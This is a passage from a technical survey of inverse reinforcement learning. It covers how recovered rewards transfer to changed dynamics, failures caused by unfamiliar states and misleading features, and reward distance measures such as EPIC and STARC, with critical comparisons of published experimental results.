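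The modular method estimates the reward from the source log, freezes it and then solves the planning problem in the target, so any error in the source Bellman equation passes straight into the target reward. The coupled method solves both Bellman equations as one problem, using a set of test functions to penalise violations of either equation. The penalties on source errors then reflect how much each error matters for the target policy, and the direct effect of a small source error cancels to first order. Halving that error halves its direct contribution under the modular method and cuts it to about a quarter under the coupled one. Both methods still have sampling error from the target log and error from estimating the source transitions.

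The coupled method needs broader coverage in return. Both methods need the source log to cover the states and actions that the reference policy reaches, and the target log to cover those that the best target policy reaches. Hao and colleagues also require the source log to cover the states and actions that the best target policy reaches in the target environment. This requirement fails if the new dynamics take the agent to states the demonstrator never visited. Their main analysis assumes that the demonstrator's action probabilities are known, and an extension covers estimated ones.

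With unlimited data the two methods give the same answer, so coupling does not correct a wrong anchor. In the three-state world, an analyst who fixed the reward for "go" at 0 would get the advantage reward from either method. After the swap, the agent would then stay in S.

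## Experiments on transfer to changed dynamics

In most transfer experiments, the experimenter fits a reward to demonstrations in a source environment, changes the dynamics, trains a new agent on the recovered reward in the changed environment, and scores that agent with the true reward. An agent trained on the true reward in the changed environment gives a rough ceiling for this score. A policy transferred from the source environment without retraining shows whether the change was large enough to need a reward at all.

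### The moved wall and the disabled ant

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed the tests that several later papers reuse. They fitted two kinds of reward with adversarial IRL, one that could depend only on the state and one that could also depend on the action.

Fu and colleagues first used random worlds with 16 states and four actions, in which any action taken in one particular state earns 1 and actions in all other states earn 0. The state-only fit recovered this reward up to a constant, while the state-action fit recovered a shaped advantage. When they then changed the transition probabilities, an agent using the state-only reward did as well as one using the true reward, but an agent using the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing at random.

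The second test was a small maze where a point agent had to reach a goal behind a wall. The way round the wall was on the left during training and on the right afterwards. Only the state-only version of adversarial IRL consistently led the agent to the goal. The state-action rewards led it along the old path, which the wall now blocked. Similarly, the advantage reward makes an agent keep pressing "go" after the swap in the three-state world.

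In the third test, the demonstrator was a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it needed a different gait to run forwards. An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, compared with 315.5 for an agent trained on the true reward. A policy from GAIL, an adversarial imitation method that doesn't produce a reusable reward, ran almost perfectly on the intact ant but scored −58.8 on the disabled one.

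GAN-GCL, an older adversarial method, also failed on the disabled ant with both kinds of reward, scoring −44.8 and −43.4. This is weak evidence about transfer, because GAN-GCL had trouble learning the original task too. The comparison between the two versions of adversarial IRL is more informative, since restricting the reward to the state seems to have enabled transfer.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can make imitation worse. In a separate test on the half-cheetah with unchanged dynamics, adversarial IRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a state-action reward, while the demonstrator scored 1,811.

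Some later methods tried to achieve transfer without the restriction. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Boots and Yip, 2018) fits a reward that depends on both state and action, and learns the shaping term separately from a measure of the agent's influence over its next state. *oIRL* (2020) uses a policy made of longer sub-behaviours, called options, and also claims that its rewards generalise in transfer tasks.

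### Repeating the ant result

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, couldn't reproduce the published ant score for adversarial IRL. Their own method adjusts a state-only reward until a soft-optimal agent visits states in the same proportions as the demonstrator, so it needs the demonstrator's states but not its actions. On the disabled ant, they report an average return of 141.1 for their method and 145.5 for maximum-entropy IRL, a much older method they used as a baseline.

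In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob (2020) repeated both the maze and ant experiments with 50 demonstrations and ten random seeds. He replaced the policy optimiser of Fu and colleagues with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old runs and so needs fewer new ones. His agent solved the changed maze, although its scores varied widely between seeds, but it failed on the disabled ant.

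Arnob suggests that the particular changes to the ant's body may have made relearning easier for Fu and colleagues. His procedure also differed from theirs. He retrained the policy learned in the source environment, and he notes that such a policy explores little. In the maze, letting an expert policy take up to 100 steps before the learner took over improved the scores and made them more consistent. The reward was the same with and without the expert's steps, so a poor transfer score can reflect poor exploration rather than a poor reward.

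| Study | What the agent on the disabled ant used | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | GAIL policy, not retrained | −58.8 |
| Fu and colleagues | Adversarial IRL reward, state-only | 130.3 |
| Ni and colleagues | f-IRL reward | 141.1 |
| Ni and colleagues | Maximum-entropy IRL reward | 145.5 |
| Fu and colleagues | True reward | 315.5 |
| Arnob | True reward, with SAC | 1,089 |

The last two rows show that the ceiling depends heavily on the optimiser. Ni and colleagues trained their agents with SAC but compared them with 315.5, which Fu and colleagues had obtained with a different optimiser. f-IRL achieves 45 per cent of that figure. It achieves only 13 per cent of Arnob's 1,089, assuming that the two papers ran the ant for equally long episodes.

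The comparison in Ni and colleagues' paper has other problems. Their score for the GAIL policy, −29.9, is the one Fu and colleagues reported for the maze, not the ant. The appendix gives the number of demonstrations as 16 in one place and 32 in another. Ni and colleagues also write there that f-IRL beats the other methods by a large margin when it has up to 50 demonstrations. But the f-IRL score, 232.5, comes from its best seed, while the score for adversarial IRL is still Fu and colleagues' average.

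Adversarial IRL was hard to reproduce even without a change of dynamics. In Ni and colleagues' tests, despite extensive tuning, it achieved almost no return on the hopper, the walker and the ant, and 19 per cent of the demonstrator's return on the half-cheetah. Two years later, *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) reported good imitation with it on the same types of robot. The state-only version scored 2,719 on the ant, compared with the demonstrator's 2,958. Ni and colleagues had used SAC, whereas Luo and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from fresh runs of the current policy.

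### The choice of policy optimiser

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared SAC and PPO in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For imitation alone, SAC learned faster and reached higher returns on four simulated robots, provided that the policy was updated several times for each update of the classifier. For transfer, PPO did better.

They used five pairs of environments. Three were mazes with different walls, one was the ant with disabled legs, and one was an ant with legs twice as long. For each pair, they learned a reward in the source environment with either PPO or SAC, then used that reward to train a new agent in the target environment, again with either PPO or SAC.

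Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever optimiser trained the new agent. Rewards learned with PPO did best in all five pairs when the new agent used SAC, with results close to those for the true reward. The paper reports these results as learning curves over five seeds. Rewards saved at six different points late in training worked about equally well, so a lucky stopping point is unlikely to explain the results.

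This result also counts against the paper's earlier claim that a good policy can't come from a bad reward. The rewards learned with SAC produced the better imitators but failed to transfer.

Zhang and colleagues explain the failure with a theorem. Because of SAC's entropy bonus, the recovered reward in their derivation contains the extra term

γα × expected log π(a′ | s′),

which depends on the source dynamics. But they assume that the demonstrator maximises return without the bonus. In a finite world such a demonstrator normally has one best action in each state and takes it with probability 1, and since log 1 = 0, the extra term vanishes. If the demonstrator is instead soft-optimal with the same α, the entropy term appears in both Bellman equations and cancels.

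A more likely cause is that the method counts the entropy bonus twice. The −log π(a | s) term in adversarial IRL's policy reward is already an entropy bonus with weight 1, and SAC adds another with weight α. The equilibrium in the previous section requires a total weight of 1. Arnob's results partly support this explanation. He compared four update rules on the intact ant and found that imitation was far better when he trained the policy on the recovered reward alone, without the −log π term. However, that comparison used a single seed. His reward also still failed on the disabled ant, so double counting can't be the only cause.

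In their later paper on the rank condition, Zhang and colleagues again recommend PPO in the source environment and SAC in the target, but they give a different reason, the variance that comes from training on runs of older policies.

The first half of that recommendation is hard to follow with only a fixed log, because PPO needs new runs from every version of the policy. Offline, those runs would have to come from a learned simulator.

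### Changed gravity

Luo and colleagues studied a problem unrelated to shaping. By the end of adversarial training, the current policy is good and the classifier can no longer identify bad ones, so it gives misleading rewards to a new agent, which starts out with a bad policy. In a test on the half-cheetah, classifiers saved late in GAIL training gave higher rewards to low-scoring behaviour than to high-scoring behaviour.

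The DARL method makes two changes. It saves the classifier every five iterations and averages the rewards from all the saved versions. It also encodes each state and action before passing them to the classifier, and penalises any information in the encoding that helps to predict the next state. The aim is a reward that can depend on actions but not on the source dynamics.

The second change can remove the goal if the penalty is too strong. In the three-state world, "go" in M is the only choice that leads to G. If the code contained no information about the next state, it couldn't be used to tell this choice from the others, so no reward based on it could favour entering G. Luo and colleagues found that DARL is sensitive to the weight of the penalty. They set it to 0.0003 for the hopper and the walker, 0.01 for the half-cheetah and 1 for the ant. An analyst without the true reward couldn't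 compare returns to choose among these values.

The tests used four simulated robots with eight demonstrations each. Luo and colleagues drew 20 gravity values, from roughly half to nearly twice the normal strength, and picked one at random for each run. They trained new agents under these conditions and measured "reward consistency", the share of policy updates that count as improvements under both the recovered and the true reward, or under neither.

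| Robot | DARL | Adversarial IRL, state-only | Adversarial IRL, state-action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Walker | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

Random guesses would agree about half the time, so both versions of adversarial IRL provided little or no guidance here. But each reward was judged on the sequence of policies trained with it, so the columns don't compare the rewards on the same behaviour.

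DARL's returns came close to those from training on the true reward. They were also at least as good as those of a GAIL policy transferred without retraining. That baseline is stronger here than in the earlier tests, because the old policies still worked to some extent under changed gravity, whereas the disabled ant's old policy couldn't move forwards at all. When Luo and colleagues also changed the damping of the joints, DARL did much worse on the ant than the GAIL policy. So the reward failed under the larger change, where a good reward would have been more useful.

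A new agent trained on DARL's reward for the hopper didn't reach the demonstrator's level even under the original gravity. Removing the penalty on next-state information worked better there, which suggests that the penalty had discarded information the reward needed.

### Different dynamics during the fitting

In the experiments so far, the dynamics changed only after the reward had been learned. They can also differ between demonstrator and learner while the reward is being learned, for example when a robot with weak motors learns from a stronger one and can practise only with its own body.

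The three-state world shows how this goes wrong for the likelihood gradient, which adjusts the weights to match the learner's feature totals to the demonstrator's. The soft-optimal demonstrator's discounted totals were 0.944 for moving from S to M and 0.806 for entering G. If "go" fails half the time for the learner, its totals are only 0.909 and 0.744 even when it always chooses "go". No reward can close these gaps, so the fit raises both weights forever.

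In this case the learner still heads for G, because both weights stay positive. In a richer environment, a learner trying to match totals it cannot reach could distort the balance between goals. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano et al., 2020) addresses this kind of mismatch between learner and demonstrator.

An analyst who knows or can estimate the demonstrator's dynamics can avoid the problem by fitting the reward under those dynamics and using the learner's dynamics only for planning. The offline methods described earlier fit the reward this way when the logged transitions come from the demonstrator's environment.

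### How much of the evidence is offline

The five experimental studies whose results appear above, by Fu, Arnob, Ni, Luo, Zhang and their colleagues, all started from stored demonstrations, but none was strictly offline. Each used live interaction with the source environment to fit the reward, and with the target environment to train the new agent.

Both groups used millions of steps of interaction. Zhang and colleagues treated a reward as learned after 4 million steps in the maze and 9 million with the ant. Luo and colleagues had 8,000 logged steps per robot and ran 500 iterations of 10,000 live steps, 5 million in total.

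| Study | Changes of dynamics | Demonstrations | Outcome of the best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | New transition probabilities in small worlds; one moved wall; one disabled ant | Number unknown for the transfer tests, according to Ni and colleagues | Matched the true reward in the small worlds; 41 per cent of its return on the ant |
| Arnob | The same wall and ant | 50 | Solved the maze unreliably; failed on the ant |
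| Ni and colleagues | The same ant | 16 or 32 | Slightly above the published adversarial IRL score |
| Luo and colleagues | 20 gravity values on four robots, then joint damping as well | 8 per robot | Close to the true reward for gravity; poor on the ant with damping |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three pairs of mazes; two altered ants | Between 10,000 and a million steps in a check on data size | Close to the true reward in all five pairs |

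The papers test a narrow range of changes, since three reuse the maze and all but the one by Luo and colleagues use the disabled ant. Someone who develops a method on these tasks can tune it until it passes, and success is then weaker evidence that the method will handle a new change in dynamics.

The goals in these tests also suit the methods. In the random worlds of Fu and colleagues, the true reward depends only on the state, as their theorem requires. The maze and the robots fit this condition less exactly. The standard reward for these robots is mainly forward speed, minus a penalty for large motor commands, so it depends partly on the action. But a state-only reward can still largely express the goal of reaching a place or running forwards. These tests therefore don't show how a state-only reward would transfer if the demonstrator cared mostly about effort or about how it carried out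 the task.

All the demonstrators were programs trained on the reward that the experimenters later used for scoring. Luo and colleagues' demonstrators were also deterministic, so their logs contained no occasional mistakes to learn from.

The more recent experiments by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour and by Villin and colleagues, described in the previous section, test a wider range of dynamics, but in grids, mazes and random environments instead of simulated robots. Villin and colleagues' main procedure isn't offline either.

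Yue and colleagues' test of CLARE comes closer to a strict test because they fitted the reward from a log. However, their new agent learned by interacting with the environment, and the dynamics stayed the same. Hao and colleagues' two logs, one from the demonstrator and one from the target environment, are the right inputs for a strict test.

A strict test would fit the reward and train the new agent from those two logs alone, using the live environment only for the final score. The fairer baseline would be an agent trained on the true reward from the same target log, because an agent trained live can explore parts of the target environment that the log doesn't cover. The gap between the two scores would then measure the performance lost by using the recovered reward, separately from the loss caused by the limited log.

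## Unfamiliar states and misleading features

A recovered reward can mislead an agent even when actions have the same effects as in the log. Suppose a robot learns from demonstrations of someone carrying coffee around a laptop, and now has to carry a vase of flowers past a phone. No demonstration included a vase or a phone, so the fitted reward may give this scene an arbitrary value. Or the reward may encode the wrong goal, such as avoiding laptops, when the person wanted to keep liquids away from things that water damages.

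*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) draws the same distinction and calls the two failures out-of-distribution misgeneralisation and reward misspecification. They often occur together, but a remedy for one can leave the other unchanged.

### How a planner finds the overestimates

Suppose S in the three-state world also has doors to side rooms that no run in the log enters. Entering a room ends the run with a true reward of 0. The fitted reward for each room is just error, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. A planner that includes the doors among its options compares the highest fitted room reward with the value of walking to G, which is 0.9.

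Any single room has a 4 per cent chance of looking better than G. With ten rooms, the chance that at least one looks better is 31 per cent, and with a hundred it is 97 per cent. The errors average zero, but the planner chooses the room that looks best. If the agent can stay in a room and collect its reward at every step, a reward of 0.09 is enough to beat G, and a single room has a 43 per cent chance of reaching that.

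IRL partly protects against this because the likelihood gradient lowers the reward wherever the simulated agent goes more often than the demonstrator did. If the simulator included the doors, an overvalued room would attract the simulated agent, and the next updates would lower the room's reward. But an offline simulator learns only from logged transitions, and short rollouts or an uncertainty penalty keep the simulated agent close to them. Rewards in the rooms can then stay wrong until someone uses them to plan in the real environment.

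### Low error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) argues that a learned reward can have low error on the training distribution and still produce a policy with high regret.

Let ε be the average absolute error of the learned reward over the data, once a normalisation has removed harmless differences such as shaping. Write J for true return, Ĵ for return under the learned reward, π* for the truly best policy and π̂ for the policy that is best under the learned reward. Since Ĵ(π̂) is at least Ĵ(π*),

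regret = J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [ J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) ] + [ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ].

Each bracket is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the average reward error over the states and actions that the policy in question visits. If every state-action pair makes up at least a share p of the data, no policy can visit a pair more than 1/p times as often as the data do. Therefore

regret ≤ 2ε / [ p(1 − γ) ].

Low error guarantees low regret if the data cover every pair and the error is small compared with the rarest pair's share of the data. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.001, the bound is 20,000ε, so the average error must be below 0.000005 to guarantee regret below 0.1.

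For any fixed average error, some distribution of data allows a large regret. Suppose one side room makes up a ten-thousandth of the data, its reward is too high by 1, and every other reward is exact. The average error is 0.0001, but the agent walks into the room and loses the whole 0.9. If the room is missing from the data, p is 0 and the bound does not limit the regret.

An analyst doing IRL is in an even weaker position, because the log contains no rewards and so the analyst can't measure ε. They can measure how well the fitted policy predicts held-out actions, but many wrong rewards produce policies that predict those actions perfectly.

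Some theorems bound the error on new data by the error on old data plus a term for how different the two are. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) gives such a bound for rewards learned from preferences between texts. The added term is K/2 times the distance between the two sets of texts, where K limits how fast the learned reward can change. The theorem bounds average error, not regret. As stated, it requires only the learned reward to be smooth, which can't be enough. If people's preferences reverse between two nearly identical sets of texts, a smooth reward that is almost always right on one set can be almost always wrong on the other.

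### High accuracy with poor behaviour

The clearest experiments on this problem come from preference learning. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted rewards to comparisons between pairs of runs, not to demonstrations. They made an agent trained on the true reward act at random some of the time to produce runs of varying quality. They used the true reward to label the better run in each pair, fitted a neural network to 52,326 of these comparisons, and tested it on pairs from separate runs. Then they trained a new agent on the fitted reward for a million steps.

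| Task | Test accuracy of the fitted reward | True return: fitted reward / true reward | Success rate: fitted reward / true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a two-jointed arm | 96.6% | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feed a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a patient's arm | 92.8% | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the agent trained on the fitted reward scored higher under that reward than the far better agent trained on the true reward, so poor optimisation doesn't explain the low returns.

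The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. In the training runs, faster joint movement correlated very slightly with higher reward, and the network gave speed a small positive weight. This misleading feature did little harm at the speeds in the data, but it led the new agent to spin much faster than in any training run. In those unfamiliar states, the speed term dominated the learned reward and the error grew.

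Distances between the learned and true rewards showed the same pattern. Tien and colleagues measured them with EPIC, which is designed to ignore differences that don't affect which policy is best. In one comparison, a larger network reduced the distance from 0.233 to 0.210 on the training data, but increased it from 0.598 to 0.707 on the states that the new agent visited. Validation accuracy didn't reveal the problem either, since some networks with 99.5 per cent accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent.

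These results don't carry over directly to IRL. Tien and colleagues fitted the reward once and then optimised it, whereas most IRL methods alternate between the two steps. If a simulated arm learned to spin, its motion would differ from the demonstrator's, and the next reward update would lower the weight on speed. This correction requires a simulator that is accurate for fast spinning, and an offline log is unlikely to contain the data needed to build one. A log of demonstrations also usually contains less bad behaviour than the runs that Tien and colleagues compared, so it provides less direct evidence about what to avoid.

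### Using one log's reward to label another

Zeng and colleagues also report positive evidence. They fitted a reward with offline ML-IRL, using expert demonstrations and the medium-expert transitions. They then labelled every transition in the medium-replay set with this reward and trained an agent on the result with MOPO, the offline planner with an uncertainty penalty. They report that this agent performed about as well as one trained by running offline ML-IRL directly on the medium-replay set. With ten demonstrations, the direct method had scored 2,890 on the hopper, 9,383 on the half-cheetah and 4,093 on the walker. They give the results for the transferred reward only as learning curves.

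The two logs cover the same robots, physics and task, but medium-replay includes a learner's early failures, whereas part of medium-expert comes from an expert-level policy. The experiment therefore tested whether the reward gives sensible values for clumsier movements than those it was fitted on. It did not test the reward on new objects, places or tasks.

Within that range, the result is encouraging. In Yue and colleagues' table, the medium half-cheetah data score 4,668, about half of what offline ML-IRL achieves with medium-replay transitions. If the transferred reward matched offline ML-IRL's performance, it must have led the agent to behave better than most of the behaviour in the log. But Zeng and colleagues didn't train an agent on the same log with the true reward, so it is unclear how much performance was lost by using the recovered one.

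Zeng and colleagues' tasks were also favourable. Tien and colleagues tested the half-cheetah too, and their fitted reward was roughly right once they had 7,140 comparisons. They attribute this to the true reward being simple, since it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs. Zeng and colleagues' other two robots also have to move forwards, so a misleading feature was unlikely to do much harm in their test.

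### When two goals fit the same log

A misleading feature can get into the reward even when there are no unfamiliar states. In CoinRun, a video game that *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses as an example, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so an agent can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. The laptop demonstrations are ambiguous in the same way.

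| Carried object | Object on the table | If the goal is to avoid laptops | If the goal is to keep liquids from things water damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Laptop | Detour | Detour |
| Stapler | Laptop | Detour | Straight path |
| Juice | Phone | Straight path | Detour |
| Stapler | Steel pan | Straight path | Straight path |

Only the second and third rows distinguish the two goals. If the log contains just the first and last, more demonstrations of the same kind won't help, and which goal the fitting method recovers will depend on factors unrelated to the demonstrator, such as which features the analyst listed.

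GIFT (Generalizing Intent for Flexible Test-Time rewards) fits an ordinary maximum-entropy reward to the demonstrations, as a weighted sum of features such as the distance between two objects, and then keeps it fixed. A language model, GPT-4o, makes the remaining choices in three steps.

1. **Infer the intent.** The model receives the demonstrations together with reference runs, such as the shortest path in the same scene. Both are lists of named measurements, for example how close the cup is to the laptop at each step. The model proposes three motives that would explain the difference, most likely first.
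2. **Find what makes objects similar.** From these motives, the model derives questions that group the objects, such as whether water would damage them.
3. **Match the new objects.** The model matches each object in a new scene to a training object with the same role, or labels it a distractor.

The robot then scores a planned path as if the new objects were the training objects they match, leaving all positions unchanged. Suppose the fitted reward penalises moving the coffee close to the laptop. In a new scene, the model might match juice to the coffee and a phone to the laptop, so a path that takes the juice over the phone gets the same penalty. The model would label a stapler a distractor, so the robot could carry it straight over a laptop.

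Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with a robot arm: carrying a mug, sweeping paper items away from a spill, packing a backpack and putting things in a drawer. The last two each had two possible intents, such as packing art supplies or packing reading material. The tasks drew on more than 50 objects, with different ones for training and testing. (The abstract calls all of these unseen, but the description of the experiments counts the training objects among them.)

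The measure was the share of pairs of new paths in which the aligned reward favoured the path the simulated person preferred. GIFT beat the next best method by about 7 per cent on the first two tasks and 20 per cent on the last two. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by prompting the same language model without giving it the intent. Matching by appearance or description rated a toothbrush or a broomstick as a good match for a paintbrush, and modelling clay as a poor one. The language model without the intent missed many relevant objects. On a real robot arm, GIFT favoured packing the clay and storing a phone as a valuable.

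These results show that a language model can often guess which category a person has in mind, but the test was set up so that such guesses would succeed. The prompt instructs the model to describe categories rather than particular objects, and every true intent in the experiments was a category. Someone worried about one particular laptop would have produced the same log, and GIFT would have inferred the wrong intent. The scores also come from comparing given paths and, on the real arm, from choosing among four candidates, so neither test lets a planner search freely for a path that the reward overvalues.

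Amin and colleagues also prove that matching objects changes a path's reward by at most a constant times the total dissimilarity between the new states and their matches. But this change is measured from the value that the learned reward would have given the new path without matching, and GIFT was designed because that value may be arbitrary. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the learned reward already treats objects with similar roles alike. It doesn't limit how far the reward after matching can be from what the person wanted.

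### What each remedy can fix

Conservatism addresses unfamiliar states by penalising them. When Yue and colleagues made CLARE more conservative, performance with 10,000 expert pairs improved, although the best setting varied by task. The penalty must itself be reliable. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to detect when an agent had left the training data, and penalised the agent when it did. Performance got even worse because the agent also learned to exploit the classifier's errors.

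Conservatism can't correct a misleading feature. If an agent carrying a stapler detours around a laptop, it is following a familiar path, so a penalty on unfamiliar paths only makes the detour more likely.

**More varied logs** can help with both failures, but each needs a different kind of variation. Extra transitions from anyone, such as those that offline ML-IRL and CLARE use, extend the simulator to more states, so the fit can detect and lower overestimated rewards there. But only the demonstrator's own behaviour, in cases where the two goals call for different actions, can show whether the demonstrator cared about laptops or liquids. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6 to 60 per cent, but the robot still learned to move the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. Nearly all the training runs had approached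 from the front, where moving further in that direction also brought the spoon closer to the mouth.

With a fixed log, an analyst can at least check which features always vary together, and report the goals that the log can't separate.

**Knowledge of the relevant features** mainly addresses the second failure. When Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles and speeds from the reaching task's inputs, performance improved drastically. This didn't help with feeding, where the reward depended on the misleading quantity, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. In the scratching task, the network had all the measurements it needed but couldn't combine them to detect a scratch, and adding an indicator for a successful scratch greatly improved performance.

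Leaving out a relevant feature can be worse than including an irrelevant one. In a separate feeding experiment, the success rate fell from 97 to 4 per cent when the reward network couldn't observe what happened to the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent with the same limited view succeeded 99 per cent of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward but not for doing the task.

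Language can supply that knowledge when nobody has listed the features by hand. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for the instruction. During fitting, the method adds random noise to each of the other numbers in turn and penalises any resulting change in the reward. Unlike deleting those numbers, this lets the reward still depend on one that the language model wrongly left unmarked, if the demonstrations support it strongly enough.

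If the instruction is just "Stay away", a second model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and proposes what the person meant. Hwang and colleagues report up to 15 per cent better performance than earlier methods that use language, with up to 4.7 times less data. The instructions are evidence from the demonstrator that a log of states and actions doesn't contain, so someone has to record them during the demonstration.

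GIFT needs no instructions, so it can work with an existing log, but it relies more on the language model's assumptions about what people usually want. It also partly addresses the first failure, because the reward never has to evaluate an unfamiliar object. It does not protect against unfamiliar movements. If a familiar cup moves far faster than in any demonstration, it still gets whatever value the fitted reward happens to give it.

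## Testing whether the recovered reward is the intended goal

GIFT and Masked IRL rely on a language model to guess what the demonstrator meant, so someone still has to check whether the resulting reward is right. The table lists five tests, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a failure reveals | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Predict held-out actions | The reward and the behavioural model don't explain the behaviour | Any shaped version of the true reward |
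| Train a new agent on the reward in the same environment | The reward is wrong in places that an agent visits while learning | Any shaped version of the true reward |
| Refit with other seeds, normalisations and discount factors | The conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice | An error that all the fits share |
| Inspect the reward on constructed cases | The reward responds to the wrong feature | Errors in cases that nobody constructed |
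| Train an agent where rival goals call for different actions | The reward expresses a rival goal | Rivals that nobody listed |

### Why prediction and retraining are not enough

Shaping does not change a noisy demonstrator's choice probabilities or the ranking of policies. The true reward and the advantage reward therefore give any held-out run exactly the same likelihood, and an agent trained on either one walks to G.

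Retraining can also miss errors unrelated to shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

Retraining catches some bad rewards if the new agent starts from scratch. Gleave and colleagues used adversarial IRL to fit rewards in Fu and colleagues' maze. The policies learned during fitting scored −5.4 with a state-only reward and −5.1 with a state-action reward, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward (−5.2). But new agents trained on the same two rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were apparently reasonable along the original policies' paths but misleading elsewhere. After a wall in the maze moved, the state-only reward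 led to a score of −22.7, compared with −6.6 for the true reward, so this experiment didn't reproduce Fu and colleagues' successful transfer.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing two reward functions value by value is misleading. Doubling a reward function changes its values but not the agent's decisions. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for entering G are nearly equal, yet they give the agent opposite goals. Two families of distance measures avoid this problem by removing shaping and normalising the scale before comparing.

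Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which works as follows.

1. **Remove shaping.** Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are both drawn at random, and let m̄ be the average of m over states. Replace R(s, a, s′) by R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄. Any potential in R also appears in m with the opposite sign, so it cancels.
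2. **Normalise and compare.** Compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. Correlation ignores scale and added constants. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.

EPIC doesn't use the dynamics. If the chosen set includes every transition, a distance of 0 means the two rewards have the same optimal policies in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. But EPIC needs rewards for transitions that never happen, such as a jump from S to G. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward is inaccurate on such transitions because they lie outside its training data. A fixed log makes this problem worse, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies distances for cases where many transitions are missing.

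Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the dynamics instead. STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison and covers a family of distances. One of them has these steps:

1. **Remove shaping and redistribution.** Choose any policy and compute its value function V under the reward in question. Replace the reward for each state and action by the expected value of r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s).
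2. **Normalise.** Divide the result by the square root of its sum of squares, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. **Compare.** Subtract one standardised reward from the other, take the square root of the sum of squares, and halve it. The distance again runs from 0 to 1.

The choice of policy affects the size of the distance but not whether it is zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that it bounds the worst-case regret from above and below. Two rewards are therefore close if and only if optimizing either one can cause only a little regret under the other, relative to the range of possible returns.

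For the three-state world, we choose the policy that always waits. Removing shaping then sets the reward for waiting to 0, as an anchor does. The table shows the true reward and the advantage reward, stored by action, after the first step.

| State | Action | True, original world | Advantage, original world | True, after the swap | Advantage, after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | go | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
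| S | stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| M | go | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M | stay | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |

In the original world, waiting forever in M earns −1 under the advantage reward. The entry for "go" in M is therefore 0 + 0 − (−1) = 1, and the entry for "stay" is −0.1 − 0.9 + 1 = 0. The two columns are identical, so the distance is 0.

After the swap, waiting means pressing "go", which earns 0 under the advantage reward. V is then 0 everywhere, so the first step changes nothing. Dividing by 0.135 gives −0.67 and −0.74 for "stay" in S and M, compared with 0 and 1 under the true reward. The differences are 0.67 and 1.74, and the distance is 0.93. This is close to the maximum, which fits the earlier finding that the best policy ranks last under this reward after the swap. If the analyst stores the advantage reward by transition, the distance is 0 in both worlds.

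A distance of 0 in the original world is therefore not evidence that the reward will transfer. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing the distance with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used. EPIC does detect the problem without any information about the swap. The EPIC distance between the true reward and the advantage reward stored by action is 0.32 when states and actions are drawn uniformly, any arrival in G is worth 1, and the comparison set is the four possible moves.

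Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random worlds with 32 states. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the version of STARC that used the same kind of normalisation. Estimates are much rougher when states are continuous. For a simulated reaching arm, the STARC distance estimated from samples between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of 0, on a scale where an exactly opposite reward should score 2. The estimates still ranked the rewards sensibly, so with continuous states they are more useful for ordering candidates than for measuring distances.

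### Stability across arbitrary choices

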